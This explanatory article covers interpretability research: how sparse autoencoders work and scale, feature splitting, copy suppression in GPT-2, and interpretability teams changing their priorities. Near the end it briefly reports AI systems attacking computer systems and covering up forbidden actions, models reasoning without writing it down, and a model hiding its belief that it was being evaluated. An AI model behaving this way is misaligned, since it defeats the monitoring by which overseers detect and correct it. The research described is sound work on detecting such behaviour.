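$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the patterns and $b$ is a learned offset. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of $n$ directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

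$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Only $k$ of the scores in $z$ are nonzero, so $\hat{x}$ is a mixture of $k$ dictionary entries. Training adjusts the patterns, the directions and the offset to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Instead of fixing $k$, earlier versions penalised the sum of the scores, which also made the scores too small.

Nobody labels the entries during training, so researchers read the passages that activate an entry and try to work out what they have in common. Researchers often call the entries features, but as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and the number of features in the model is unknown.

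### Sixteen million entries and a remainder

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. Seven per cent of the entries were "dead", meaning that they had not been active in 10 million tokens, which left about 15 million live entries. Templeton and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were live. The smaller dictionary had more live entries partly because the OpenAI researchers had found ways to keep entries from dying. Without these methods, up to 90 per cent of entries died in some of their tests.

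Larger dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of dictionary entries, so ten times as many entries required about 4.5 times as much text. Even with 40 billion tokens, the autoencoder could not learn features that emerge only in long documents or conversations, because the researchers fed the model 64 tokens at a time.

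Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a formula for the share of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain. With 32 active entries, it comes to about

$$1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

| Dictionary entries, $n$ | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% |
| 1 million | 36% |
| 16 million | 30% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

The first term shrinks by about 11 per cent each time the dictionary doubles. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similarly slow decline for vectors that summarise scientific texts, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18. The second term does not shrink as the dictionary grows, and allowing 128 active entries instead of 32 lowers it only to about 18 per cent. The OpenAI researchers suggest that this remainder may include noise or kinds of structure that a sparse mixture cannot capture, so it is unclear how much of it the model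 uses.

The total error matters. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the largest dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same dictionary did much better on an older measure, recovering 98.2 per cent of the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. But setting a whole layer's activations to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

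### Why the count keeps growing

A growing number of entries is weak evidence that a model is complex, because a larger dictionary can also split one feature into several. Suppose a small dictionary has one entry for days of the week and another for dates. A larger one might have more specific entries, such as "Monday in a date" and "Monday in a story". Since each activation can use only $k$ entries, replacing two general entries with one specific entry leaves room for another. Training therefore favours splitting even if the model represents the day and the date separately.

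An unlimited dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly using a single active entry, but, as the OpenAI researchers note, it would reveal no structure.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. The paper tested whether the number of features would converge in small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple tasks whose structure was known. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a moderate penalty for using many entries, the number of features levelled off. With a weak penalty it was still growing in the largest dictionaries, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The number of features depended on a setting the researcher chose, although the paper argues that comparisons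 between networks are still valid if the settings are the same.

One such comparison suggests that larger models have more structure. Within the GPT-4 family, the OpenAI researchers needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error in larger models, with 32 active entries in every case. But larger models usually also have wider layers, and the longer vectors these produce may be harder to approximate with 32 entries even if they contain no additional concepts.

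The entries may not reflect anything the model has learned, either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a dictionary can pick up patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would show how many entries arise this way.

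### A simple account that survives ordinary text

Broad text does not always make a model look more complicated. In the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John, a few attention heads lower the score of the correct name, so they seem to work against the task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that a single rule accounts for most of what that head does.

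In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. With Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, so the head lowers its score in the same way. "Mary" is the right answer, but the reduction is usually too small to change the model's choice.

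McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5 per cent of cases in which the head had the greatest effect, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted the rule. They then examined the head's weights, which do not depend on any choice of prompts. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token's score was among the ten it lowered most. For 96 per cent, when the model predicted a token, the head attended most strongly to that same token.

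The main test was to remove everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only where it lowered the score of the token it was attending to. They also kept only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and replaced the output from the rest with averages. If $D$ is the average change in the model's predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, the share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

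$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{rule only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

The figure was 76.9 per cent over OpenWebText and 88.1 per cent in the one per cent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

This is much stronger evidence of generality than a result from 15 templates, but it has gaps. The test did not constrain how strongly the head attended to the remaining tokens, and McDougall and colleagues do not fully explain when the head suppresses a word or by how much. A stricter version that also restricted the information guiding the head's attention explained less. The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its benefit to the model. GPT-2 small has 143 other heads, and many may not have such a simple description.

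The rule also helps explain why knocking out the name movers did so little damage. Without them, the model has no strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so the suppressing heads stop lowering that name's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the model's recovery to two such heads.

Narrow prompts can hide variety, but here they had unexpectedly misled researchers by hiding a general mechanism. Studied one task at a time, the attention head might seem to need one rule for names and another for repeated sequences of random words, where it also suppresses the obvious continuation. On broad text, both behaviours are instances of the same rule.

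### How far the comparison with brains goes

The comparison between animals and language models works best for the inputs, because giving an animal only eight reaches to make, or a model only text from a single template, limits how much the activity can vary.

Recording a language model differs from recording a brain because researchers can record every unit. Running the same prompt again also gives practically the same activations, so they don't need to average over trials. They can choose any input and replace any activation, so they can find out much more easily whether a low number of dimensions comes from the prompts or from the model.

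But no prompt set covers every input a language model could receive. The modular addition network had 12,769 possible inputs, and researchers could test them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows around $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test.

Random samples of ordinary text are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. If a mechanism is active in one passage out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 passages has about a 10 per cent chance of including even one example. Even if it does, that passage will hardly affect an average such as the 76.9 per cent for copy suppression. People also use models in situations that are rare or absent in the training text. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters stresses that models can behave in new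 ways there, and that explaining this behaviour was one of the original reasons for studying their mechanisms.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the earlier programme as breaking a model into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

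Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the safety of current models rather than narrow prompts. Developers increasingly need interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model. A model's written reasoning may also become less useful for this, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

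Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

One newer tool describes activations in words instead of counting components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to write a description of an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked such findings by other methods.

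Other researchers are more optimistic about understanding a network through its individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for hard-to-interpret neurons in an early image model, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable without a separate dictionary. If so, a dictionary's millions of entries are partly a product of the method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by the passages that activated them most, the kind of evidence that had proved misleading in BERT. They then tested the neurons, which generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.
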